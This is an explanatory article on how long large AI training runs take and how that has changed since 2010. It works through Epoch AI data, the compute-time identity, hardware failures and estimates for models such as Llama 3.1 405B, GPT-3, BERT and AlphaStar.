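# How long large AI training runs take, and how that has changed since 2010

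## What is the wall-clock length of a training run?

A training run is the process of fitting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to data, and its wall-clock length is the calendar time from start to finish. This differs from the amount of computing the run uses. A thousand chips working for one day can perform the same number of operations as one chip working for a thousand days, or nearly three years. Most notable models of the 2010s trained for days or weeks. The largest language models since 2023, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have mostly taken about three months or more. Most of the public figures on run length come from *AI Models*, a dataset that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from academic papers, press releases and news reports.

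### What happens during a run

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training improves these values in small steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). They first run a forward pass, which predicts each token from the tokens before it. A backward pass then calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the prediction error, and the training program shifts all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Each step starts from the parameters updated in the previous one, so the steps have to run one after another.

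*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such run in detail. Meta trained its largest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 405B, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Batches held 4 million tokens at first and 16 million for most of the run, and the team planned 1.2 million steps. At the speeds the paper reports for 16,384 chips, a step with a full-sized batch would take about six seconds. A run like this takes months because it has more than a million such steps.

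Hardware on this scale breaks often. Meta's team counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch. Because all the chips work in lockstep, the failure of a single one can force the whole job to restart, so the training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the optimiser (the part of the program that adjusts the parameters). The run can then resume from the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since. Effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which a run makes useful progress, and Meta's team kept it above 90%.

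Developers divide training into two phases. In pretraining, usually the longest stage, a language model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training covers all the later stages, such as fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the better ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full timetable for a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, including two short final stages on selected text and long documents, as well as time lost to crashes. Post-training took about nine.

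Work before the first step does not count towards the length of a run. Before training the 405-billion-parameter model, for example, Meta's team chose its size by training a series of test models with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the dataset's fields, includes every phase from pretraining to reinforcement learning in training time, but if a developer starts from an already published model, it excludes the time spent on that base model. A fine-tuned model can therefore have a recorded training time of a few hours even if its base model took months to train.

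### Chip-hours, compute and time

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each was in use. Ten chips running for one hour use ten chip-hours, but the wall-clock time is one hour. Developers who train on graphics processors (GPUs) usually write GPU-hours or GPU-days. For Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, Epoch AI lists 1,000 chips, 1,728 hours (72 days) of training, and about 1.72 million GPU-hours. A single chip of the same type would have needed about 196 years.

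If the number of chips increases during a run, multiplying the final number by the duration overstates the chip-hours. The Olmo 3 run used 512 chips for its first 9.5 days and 1,024 for the next 35. That comes to about 977,000 chip-hours, compared with 1.09 million if it had used 1,024 chips for all 44.5 days. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole project at $2.75 million by charging $2 an hour for each of the 1,024 chips over 56 days. This is a fair way to price a cluster reserved for the project, but it includes some chips that this run left idle.

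Chip-hours from different years are hard to compare because newer chips do more in an hour. Researchers therefore measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the work of training. For most language models, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. Epoch AI's *Estimation* therefore gives compute as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, this is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta's team published.

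Compute is also the product of what the chips can do and how long they do it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* contains the identity on which most work on training duration relies:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the maximum on the manufacturer's data sheet, in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because no workload divides perfectly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs, and Meta's team reached 38% to 43% with Llama. The Llama figures are for model FLOP utilisation, which counts only the operations that contribute to training the model. Hardware FLOP utilisation, a looser measure, counts every operation the chips execute, including those that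 do not affect the final model.

A run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (close to that of the Nvidia H100 chips that Meta used), could perform at most 10^19 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 4 × 10^18. Over a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a little less than the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If the utilisation figure applies only to the hours when the job is running, time lost to stoppages must also be subtracted. With an effective training time of 90%, the same hundred days would yield 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

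Because the identity multiplies the number of chips by the training time, a developer can reach the same total with twice the chips in half the time. The table shows four ways of producing 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The power figures follow the method in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. They start from 700 watts for each H100, multiplied by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and the building's other needs.

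| Chips | Days | Chip-hours | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 200 | 24 million | 7 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 100 | 24 million | 14 megawatts |
| 20,000 | 50 | 24 million | 28 megawatts |
| 40,000 | 25 | 24 million | 55 megawatts |

In practice, doubling the number of chips does not quite halve the training time. When Meta's team went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips while keeping the batch at 16 million tokens, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, and the larger cluster ran about 1.86 times as fast. Larger batches would give each chip more to do, but Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* explains that increases beyond a critical batch size bring diminishing returns. Training steps also have to run one after another, however many chips share the work.

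The identity can also be used to calculate the time from the other quantities. For Llama 3.1 405B, dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the output of 16,384 chips at 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second each gives 67 days, or about 75 if stoppages took a tenth of the time. Epoch AI lists 89 days. The calculation depends on accurate averages, and 16,384 may be too high for the average number of chips. Meta's team wrote of using "up to" 16,000, and stretches on fewer chips could account for the difference.

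### Why duration matters in its own right

Days and chips are worth tracking separately because, as Epoch AI points out, a longer run adds compute without any more chips or power. A developer with 10,000 chips and a 14-megawatt grid connection can double the compute of a 100-day run by extending it to 200 days. The electricity bill doubles, but the developer does not need a second data centre or another 14 megawatts. When chips or grid connections are scarce, time may be the easiest term in the identity to increase.

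A longer run delays the finished model. Until the model is ready, its developer earns nothing from it and can answer few research questions with it, while chips and training methods keep improving. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* considers a researcher with a fixed deadline, who can start early and train for longer or start later on better hardware. Beyond some length, starting later is the better choice. That length depends on how fast hardware and algorithms improve, and on whether a developer can add new chips to a run already under way.

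Duration also sets how long anyone can monitor a run. Before the model is complete, the developer can test intermediate checkpoints and stop if something looks wrong, and an outside inspector could examine the run if a law or an agreement provided for one. In the table above, the same compute would take more than six months on the smallest cluster and less than four weeks on the largest, so a regulator who knew only the total compute would not know how much time there would be to act. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the related point that estimates of future run lengths could improve proposals for technical and political oversight of AI.

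### Notable models, frontier models and growth rates

Any statement about how run lengths have changed depends on which models it covers. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it meets at least one of the criteria in its *Inclusion*: state-of-the-art performance on a recognised test, more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, historical significance, or a training cost above $1 million (or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, if that is more). Its staff can also admit a model at their discretion. Elsewhere Epoch AI still gives an older threshold of 1,000 citations, so analyses from different years may cover slightly different sets of models. Notable models need not be large. They include a robotics model that trained for under an hour and OpenAI Five, a game-playing system with a recorded training time of 296 days.

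A frontier model is among the few largest by training compute at the time of its release. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) uses the top ten, while the frontier field in the dataset itself marks the top five. Under either definition, the training compute needed to qualify rises as larger models appear, but models that have already qualified stay in the group. The frontier group is the better guide to what the biggest developers do, and the notable group is the better guide to the field as a whole. Both have large gaps. Epoch AI has a training time for only 558 of the 3,731 models in the full dataset, or 15%, so trends in duration cover only runs for which somebody published or worked out a figure.

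Researchers usually express such a trend as a yearly growth factor, the number by which a quantity is multiplied each year. A factor of 1.4 means 40% more each year, so a typical run of 30 days becomes 42 days after one year and about 161 after five. Durations double in roughly two years at a factor of 1.4, and in just under four at 1.2. Growth factors multiply, as the quantities in the identity do. If the number of chips doubled each year, their speed grew by a factor of 1.5 and run length by 1.2, and utilisation stayed constant, compute would grow by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.6 a year.

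Analysts usually estimate a growth factor with a log-linear fit, in which they plot the logarithm of each run's duration against the model's publication date and draw the straight line closest to the points. Growth by a constant factor is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the factor. For example, if one run took 10 days in 2015 and another took 80 days in 2021, the base-10 logarithm of the duration rises from 1.0 to 1.9 in six years, or 0.15 a year. The annual growth factor is therefore 10 to the power 0.15, or about 1.41. With dozens of runs, the points scatter widely around the line, and the fit describes the middle of the scatter rather than the longest runs.

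Epoch AI used this method on 38 frontier language models and estimated the uncertainty in the slope with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the same models, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. The middle 90% of the resulting slopes gives the 90% confidence interval. This interval reflects the scatter among the models in the sample, but it does not account for developers who publish no durations or for a growth rate that changed partway through the period.

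## How is the length of a run established?

Developers seldom publish a training run's start and end dates, so researchers estimate its length from the amount of computing it used, from remarks by company staff and reporters, or from how well the finished model answers questions about recent events. Estimates for the same run can differ by weeks. Much of the difference is because some estimates count the time the chips spent computing, while others count calendar time.

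### Logs and published dates

The best evidence of a run's length is a log that the engineers kept during the run. It records the dates of the first and last steps and any stoppages in between, so a reader can separate training time from downtime. Ettinger and colleagues published a timetable for Olmo 3 with most of this information, but few developers release anything so complete.

Public training records exist for two large language models from 2022. BigScience, an open research collaboration, kept a chronicle of BLOOM's training, and Meta released the logbook of the engineers who trained OPT-175B. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, outlines both runs. BLOOM was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for about three and a half months. OPT-175B was trained on about 1,000 of the same chips for two months, during which the engineers restarted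 the run by hand 35 times and replaced more than 100 servers.

Epoch AI lists 117 days for BLOOM, slightly more than Foreman's figure, but only 33 for OPT-175B. The 33 days are almost certainly computing time, excluding stoppages. OPT-175B took 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and an A100 can perform at most 312 × 10^12 operations per second. To finish in 33 days, 1,000 A100s would have needed an average utilisation of 48%, near the top of the usual range, with no stoppages. Over 60 days, they would have needed only 27%. BLOOM's 117 days imply a utilisation of 31%, which is a plausible average for a period that includes stoppages. On the calendar, BLOOM took less than twice as long as OPT-175B, although the two entries imply that it took 3.5 times as long.

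Developers' own reports can have the same ambiguity. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, gives an "effective" pretraining time of 36 days for the 2-billion-parameter model and 49 days for the 7-billion one. The team says hardware failures made the real time slightly longer, but not by how much. Training began on a new cluster that was not yet in regular service, and faulty chips, maintenance and performance tests disrupted it. Once the cluster opened to other users, every restarted job had to queue until enough servers were free, and a calendar count would include those waits. The team estimated a total of 215 days for its 40-billion-parameter model, which was still training. Because that figure is a forecast, it would need checking against the date the model was actually ready before being listed with completed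 runs.

### Failures and restarts

Llama 3.1 405B is the best-documented case of how failures stretch a large run. Of the 466 interruptions that Meta's team counted over 54 days, 47 were planned, for maintenance or for changes to the settings and data. The other 419 came without warning, about one every three hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. GPU problems alone make up 268 of the 419 in the paper's table, or 64%. (The paper gives 58.7%, because the percentage beside its largest category does not match the count.)

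The many failures took up little time because engineers had to intervene significantly only three times and software handled the other restarts. Effective training time was above 90%, so stoppages took less than 130 of the 1,296 hours, or under 17 minutes per interruption on average. If each restart had taken two hours, the stoppages would have taken 39 of the 54 days.

Recovery was much slower for OPT-175B. Its 33 days of computing took two months to complete, a delay of almost four weeks. Spread over 35 manual restarts, the delay comes to more than 18 hours each, which is too long for a restart alone. The team probably also lost time in other ways, such as repeating steps after going back to an earlier checkpoint.

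A run can also stop without anyone noticing. Foreman describes a job from May 2026 in the training of AuroraGPT, a family of models that Argonne trains on its Aurora supercomputer. The job stopped making progress after step 37 but produced no error message. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes, killed the job, replaced a server and restarted within seconds. The job had reached step 296 when its time slot on the shared machine ran out 21 minutes later. The supercomputer's log shows the job running for all 51 minutes, although it made no progress for 30 of them.

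A chip that runs slowly without failing can hold back thousands of others, and Meta's engineers had to build tools to find such chips. They also noticed that throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected GPU speed. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping runs going through interruptions, cites measurements in which competing background tasks and network faults slowed training by about 35% on average. These slowdowns lower utilisation but may not reduce effective training time, since the run is still making progress. An estimate based on the speed from a good day will therefore be too short, even after a correction for stoppages.

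Larger clusters fail more often, but not in proportion to their size. *TrainMover* also cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips. For Llama's 16,000 or so, it gives 2.7 hours, close to the average from dividing 54 days by all 466 interruptions. Counting only unexpected interruptions, the average was about 3.1 hours. By that measure, Meta's run had 16 times as many chips but failed only about 2.5 times as often, so it was roughly six times as reliable per chip. Newer hardware may explain part of the difference, as the paper also cites a finding that H100s run twice as long between failures as A100s.

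For still larger clusters, Foreman calculates that if a server fails about once a year, a job that needs 16,000 servers at once will fail about 44 times a day. Meta's results suggest that this rate may be too low. Its run used up to 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each and had 419 failures in 54 days, or one per server every 264 days. At that rate, a job on 16,000 such servers, or 128,000 GPUs, would fail about 61 times a day. With 17 minutes lost each time, it would be stopped for 17 hours a day. To keep effective training time at 90%, each recovery would have to take less than two and a half minutes. Better hardware or software that can continue without a failed server would change these figures, so they can't be used to work out how long a particular run took. But they show that a duration calculated from chip speed alone becomes less reliable as clusters grow.

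A developer may also pause a run on purpose, and a long pause adds to the calendar time even if every chip works.

### Dividing chip-hours or compute

When there is no log, the next best evidence is a published total of chip-hours, which can be divided by the number of chips to get the duration. Developers can usually read the total from their own scheduling software, and the calculation requires no assumption about how fast the chips worked. However, it requires the average number of chips over the whole run, and many developers publish only the maximum or a rounded figure.

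Rounding the number of chips can change the calculated length of a run. For Llama 2-70B, dividing the 1,720,320 GPU-hours that Epoch AI records by the listed 1,000 chips gives 71.7 days. But 1,000 looks rounded, since developers tend to use chips in powers of two, and dividing by 1,024 gives exactly 70 days. The whole number suggests that Meta's staff may have calculated the GPU-hours by multiplying 1,024 chips by 70 days. If so, the chip-hours are no more accurate than the duration used to calculate them.

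A weaker method is to divide training compute by the speed the chips achieved. This requires the number of chips and their utilisation, and utilisation is rarely available. Epoch AI's dataset of 3,731 models lists training compute for 1,429 and the number of chips for 860, but model FLOP utilisation for only 63. For the rest, an analyst has to assume a value in the usual range of 30% to 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, that range alone gives estimates from about 54 to 90 days.

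A developer can avoid the uncertainty about utilisation by timing the training steps. In its benchmarking guide for Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA calculates training time by dividing the number of tokens by the number processed per second. In its example, a step with 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens takes 12.8 seconds, or about 161,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 72 days. Like the method based on compute, this gives the length of an uninterrupted run.

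Dividing compute by speed can also be circular, because some of the compute figures in Epoch AI's dataset are calculated from the hardware and the length of the run. For Llama 2-70B, one of Epoch AI's two calculations multiplies the GPU-hours by the A100's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 40%. Dividing the result by the same speed and utilisation would only recover the GPU-hours. The other calculation uses parameters and tokens, so it is independent of the GPU-hours, and it would give 78 days on 1,000 A100s at 40% utilisation. For models whose developers publish none of these details, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark performance, and a duration derived from such an estimate would be little more than a guess.

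### Llama 3.1 405B worked out three ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to apply both methods and compare the results with Epoch AI's entry. Dividing compute by speed, as in the previous section, gives 67 days, or 68 if the chips run at 40% of the H100's peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* is a model card (a page of technical details that accompanies a model) for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. It lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the largest. Dividing these chip-hours by 16,384 chips gives 1,882 hours, or 78 days.

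| Method | Figures used | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Compute divided by speed | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP; 16,384 chips at 400 × 10^12 FLOP per second | 67 |
| The same, with attention included in the compute | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP; same chips and speed | 73 |
| Chip-hours divided by chips | 30.84 million GPU-hours; 16,384 chips | 78 |
| Epoch AI's entry | – | 89 |

Stoppages explain part of the gap between 67 and 78 days. The 67-day figure is based on chips working continuously, whereas GPU-hours normally include the time chips are idle before a job restarts. An effective training time of just over 90% would add about seven days, leaving roughly four unexplained.

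The compute figure may account for the rest. The rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the ones before it. NVIDIA's guide gives 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 × 10^12 per token, which is 9% more than the rule gives. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, the total becomes 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If Meta's team counted attention when it measured the speed of its chips, as is usual for model FLOP utilisation, the run's length should be calculated from this larger total, which raises the estimate to 73 days. Stoppages amounting to 7% of the time would then close the gap between the two methods, which fits Meta's statement that effective training time was above 90%.

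The difference between 78 and 89 days is harder to settle. A run on at most 16,384 chips needs at least 78 days to accumulate 30.84 million chip-hours, so 78 is a minimum if the total covers this run alone. But Meta's paper also lists a pretraining stage on 8,192 chips, without giving its length. If the run lasted 89 days, it used about 14,400 chips on average. Twenty-one days on 8,192 chips followed by 68 on 16,384 would produce almost exactly the published total.

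A figure near 89 days could also come from including post-training, which Epoch AI counts as training time. Llama 3 went through six rounds of it. Dividing 78 days by an effective training time of 90% also gives a close figure, 87 days, but this would count the stoppages twice if Meta's GPU-hours already include them. The model card defines its GPU-hours figure as "the total GPU time required for training each model", which doesn't make clear whether stoppages are included.

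Pretraining seems to have taken about 80 to 90 days. It could have been shorter only if the published GPU-hours include a good deal of work outside the main run. An uncertainty of about ten days matters little when comparing this model with ones from the 2010s that trained for a week, but more when comparing it with other recent models, many of which have recorded times between 90 and 105 days.

### Remarks, press reports and knowledge cutoffs

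For many commercial models, the only evidence is an executive's remark or a press report. Such remarks rarely make clear whether the time includes post-training, or whether it starts with the first step of the final run or with earlier attempts. Epoch AI notes that some of its figures rely on leaks and that developers sometimes give vague information, such as "months" of training time. "Months" could mean 60 days or 300. An exact number from a named person is better evidence, especially if it agrees with what is known about the compute and chips used.

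Press reports can introduce errors even when the developer has published good data. An article by Notebookcheck, a technology news site, stated that Meta spent over 54 days pretraining Llama 3.1 405B. In Meta's paper, 54 days is only the part of the run during which the team counted interruptions. The article also assigned 39.3 million GPU-hours to this model, but that is the total for all three sizes of Llama 3.1. That many GPU-hours would take 100 days on 16,384 chips. The article gave the number of training tokens as 16.55 trillion, which is the amount Meta's team predicted would be best for a slightly smaller model. The team trained the 405B model on 15.6 trillion.

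The weakest method starts from a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers often publish this date. Analysts can also estimate it by asking the model multiple-choice questions about dated events and finding the date after which it gets many more of them wrong. The time between the cutoff and the model's release is an unreliable measure of the run's length, because training may not start at the cutoff or end at the release.

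Llama 3.1 405B had a published data cutoff of December 2023, and Meta released it on 23 July 2024, at least 205 days later. That is more than twice any reasonable estimate of the run's length. Some of that time could have gone into preparing data before pretraining, and some into post-training and safety tests afterward. Training could also have begun before the cutoff, on older text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how the team added more recent web data in the later stages of pretraining to move the cutoff forward.

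A model's knowledge cutoff is also a poor guide to the number of runs. A developer can release several models built on the same pretrained base, all with roughly the same cutoff. Post-training can also add later facts, which makes the pretraining data seem newer than it is. At best, a cutoff shows that some training took place after a particular date, but not how long the training took. It can therefore rule out some claimed dates, such as an end date earlier than events the model can describe.

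### What Epoch AI's dataset covers

Epoch AI gathers all these kinds of evidence into one field. It includes a model only if the model is reliably documented, has a component that learns from data, and has actually been trained. Its staff find models through literature reviews, conference papers, company announcements, news coverage and suggestions from contributors. Where a developer has trained several sizes of one model, they prefer the version that used the most compute. This makes sense for tracking the frontier, but shorter runs in the same family are often missing as a result.

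The search is more thorough for some periods than others. In June 2026, the dataset contained 1,801 language models and 536 vision models developed since 2018, compared with 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018. Other fields, such as audio, have worse coverage. Prominent models usually appear in the dataset within days or weeks of release, while less prominent ones can take months.

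The durations used for the trend in notable models appear in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024), a page that Epoch AI has continued to update. The table excludes fine-tuned models, whose recorded times omit the time spent on the base model. The remaining 185 models range from a vision system published in June 2010 to a language model from July 2025.

This table has few recent models, with 30 entries from 2022 and 28 from 2023 but only ten from 2024 and three from 2025. It includes no models from Anthropic and none from OpenAI after GPT-4. Some of the companies with the largest training budgets have stopped publishing durations, so a trend line through the remaining points may miss a change at the frontier.

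Many of the published figures are approximate. About a quarter of the entries are exactly one, two, three or four weeks, or 30 or 60 days. Some runs may have lasted exactly that long, but more likely many authors wrote "a week" or "two months" and Epoch AI converted this into days. For a run of a few weeks, the error could easily be several days. This rounding has little effect on an average over dozens of models if authors are about equally likely to round up or down.

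Epoch AI also grades how reliable its records are. It considers a "Confident" record accurate within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30. Llama 3.1 405B has the highest grade in *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's table of large training runs. The grades cover compute, parameters and the size of the training data, but not training time, so the duration listed for a model with a high grade can still be unreliable.

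### Doubtful entries

Dividing a model's training compute by its listed duration gives the average speed at which the chips must have worked. If that speed seems too high or too low for the hardware, one of the figures may be wrong, or the duration may measure something other than calendar time.

Epoch AI lists 15 days for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. Training took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 15-day run would have averaged 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. OpenAI used Nvidia V100 chips, which have a peak speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and would have needed about 4,800 of them at 40% utilisation, or 10,000 at 19%. Microsoft had built OpenAI a cluster with 10,000 GPUs by then, so a 15-day run is possible. But OpenAI published the compute without a duration, and its engineers may not have had the whole cluster for the whole run. With half the chips at the same utilisation,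 training would have taken a month. The entry is best read as an estimate of computing time under favourable conditions, and is weak evidence that GPT-3 took fewer calendar days to train than OPT-175B, a model of the same size.

The 20 days listed for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, appear to be a mistake. DeepMind reported two training runs in 2017. One lasted about three days and used a neural network with 20 residual blocks, the repeated units that make up the network, and the other lasted about 40 days and used 40 blocks. Someone may have entered the smaller network's block count as the number of days. The longer run produced the stronger player, so 40 days would be the natural figure for a list of notable models.

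The most doubtful of the long entries is DreamerV3, a system from DeepMind and the University of Toronto that learns to play games. Its recorded training time of 272 days is the second longest in the table, after OpenAI Five's, but its training compute is only 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's. Over 272 days, that averages 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or 3% of the peak speed of a single A100 chip. One A100 at 40% utilisation could have done the same computation in about three weeks.

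The 272 days listed for DreamerV3 look like chip-days, perhaps summed over several simultaneous runs, unless the compute figure is far too low. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* specifies wall-clock time for this field, not GPU-hours, so such a total would not belong there. Until it is clear how the figure was calculated, DreamerV3 should not count as an example of a nine-month training run.

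## How long did training take in the 2010s?

Most well-known models of the 2010s trained for between half a day and two months. Researchers at the time usually published their hardware and training times, so readers can check many of Epoch AI's figures against the original papers.

### Image models

AlexNet, an image-recognition network that researchers at the University of Toronto published in 2012, trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. Epoch AI lists 5.5 days. The network's size depended partly on how long its developers were willing to wait and how much memory the cards had.

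Two years later, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) described a family of deeper networks now known as VGG. Each took two to three weeks to train on four GPUs. Epoch AI uses the upper figure, 21 days, for the 16-layer version, VGG16. The training program split each batch of images among the GPUs and averaged their results before changing the parameters. This was 3.75 times as fast as using one GPU, which would have needed about 7 to 11 weeks.

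Google's researchers trained for longer because they had far more images. AlexNet and VGG learned from ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million labelled pictures, while Google's internal JFT dataset had more than 300 million. For *Xception*, Chollet (2016) trained the same network design on both, using 60 GPUs each time. The ImageNet run took about three days and the JFT run over a month. He stopped the JFT run while the model was still improving, and estimated that finishing would have taken more than three months. Epoch AI lists Xception's training time as 30 days, which matches the point in the JFT run when he measured the results.

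Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, spent about two months training a model on JFT with 50 GPUs. They stopped after 36 million of a planned 90 million steps because they were short of time. At the same pace, the full schedule would have taken five months. The recorded lengths of both JFT runs therefore reflect how long the researchers could wait, and are much shorter than the training they had in mind.

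A developer with more chips could finish a larger training run in less time. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) compares Google's two-month JFT run with one from 2018, in which Facebook's researchers trained a model on Instagram photos for 22 days on 336 GPUs. Facebook's run used about 7,400 GPU-days, compared with 3,000 for Google's, but took little more than a third of the time.

### Language models

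Sutskever, Vinyals and Le trained Seq2Seq, the translation model in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), for about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs. Their first version ran on one GPU and processed 1,700 words per second, which they found too slow. They then gave each of the model's four layers its own GPU and used the other four GPUs for the calculation that picks each output word, which raised the speed to 6,300 words per second. The model went through 652 million words of text seven and a half times, which would take nine days at the higher speed and 33 days at the lower one.

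The Transformer, the design behind nearly all later large language models, was also a translation system at first. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced it, reports training two versions on eight GPUs. The smaller took 12 hours, and the larger took 3.5 days to run 300,000 steps of about a second each.

OpenAI released GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, in June 2018. Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs. OpenAI called this step expensive but noted that it only had to be done once. ELMo, another 2018 language model, trained for two weeks on three GPUs, according to *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019).

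Google published BERT-Large four months after GPT-1. *BERT* (2018) reports that pretraining the model took four days on 64 TPU chips, which are processors Google designed for AI. That comes to 256 chip-days, almost the same as GPT-1's 240, but Google used eight times as many chips and finished in less than a seventh of the time.

BERT-Large also used more compute than GPT-1, because each of its TPU chips did more work per day than each of GPT-1's GPUs. OpenAI calculated that GPT-1 used 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP, assuming that each GPU averaged about 4 × 10^12 operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that BERT-Large used 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, more than three times as much, which implies about 13 × 10^12 operations per second for each chip. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-1 is lower than OpenAI's, at 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, which would mean that BERT-Large used nearly 16 times as much.

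Google's team also trained a smaller version, BERT-Base, in four days on 16 chips. The larger version was about three times the size, and the team trained it in the same time on four times as many chips.

Google's T5-11B, from October 2019, is the largest language model of the decade with a known training time. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes a model with 11 billion parameters, trained on more than a trillion tokens. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a later study of energy use mostly by Google staff, reports that training took 20 days on 512 TPU chips. *Primer* (2021) cites a total of 10,249 chip-days, which also works out at 20 days, but this total comes from Patterson and colleagues' work, so it is not independent evidence.

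### Why compute grew much faster than training time

In 2010, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a small language model that had trained for 21 days. Nine years later, T5-11B trained for 20 days but, by Epoch AI's estimates, used about 600,000 times as much compute. Compute grew mainly because developers used many more chips and each chip became much faster.

| Model | Year | Chips | Training time | Chip-days |
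|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2 | 5–6 days | 10–12 |
| VGG | 2014 | 4 | 2–3 weeks | 56–84 |
| Seq2Seq | 2014 | 8 | 10 days | 80 |
| Xception (on JFT) | 2016 | 60 | over a month | over 1,800 |
| Transformer (large) | 2017 | 8 | 3.5 days | 28 |
| Google's JFT model | 2017 | 50 | 2 months | 3,000 |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 8 | 1 month | 240 |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 64 | 4 days | 256 |
| T5-11B | 2019 | 512 | 20 days | 10,240 |

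Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, and training T5-11B took 3.3 × 10^22, about 70,000 times as much. T5-11B trained for 3.6 times as long on 256 times as many chips, and each chip did about 75 times as many operations per second. The product of these three factors is the increase in compute. The factors differ for other pairs of models. For example, BERT-Large used about 600 times as much compute as AlexNet but trained for less time.

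Patterson and colleagues compared the same training job on different chips to show how much the hardware mattered. The larger Transformer took 3.5 days on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs, the type its developers had used, and 19 hours on eight of Google's second-generation TPU chips. The third generation cut this to about 11 hours and the fourth to 6.

Software improvements also shortened training. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues matched the original Transformer's accuracy in under five hours on eight GPUs by using larger batches and faster, less precise arithmetic. With 128 GPUs, they set a new accuracy record for English–German translation after 85 minutes of training. That run used about 180 GPU-hours, compared with about 670 for the original Transformer.

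Developers mostly used the extra speed to train larger models on more data. If they had kept training models of the same size, runs would have shrunk from days to minutes. Runs probably stayed within a few weeks partly because researchers needed results before they could decide what to try next. *FireCaffe* (2015), a paper on faster training, identifies training time as a key obstacle to developing new networks, since a single accurate image model could take weeks to train on one GPU. A team that could wait two weeks for a result in 2014 could probably wait about as long in 2019, but it could train a much larger model in that time.

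### Systems that learn by playing games

Image and language models learn from a fixed collection of data, which developers can supply as fast as the chips can process it. Game-playing systems generate much of their own data by playing, so the length of their training runs also depends on how quickly they can play.

This does not always make training slow. Epoch AI lists training times of one day for AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess, shogi and Go, and 29 days for the version of AlphaGo that played the Go champion Lee Sedol. But the decade's longest run and the run that used the most compute were both for video games. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, trained for 44 days and used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times as much as T5-11B.

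*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which a match lasts about 45 minutes. Thousands of games ran at once, mostly between copies of the latest version of the system. About every half minute of play, the machines running the games sent their data to a separate group of GPUs, which updated the parameters and sent back a new version.

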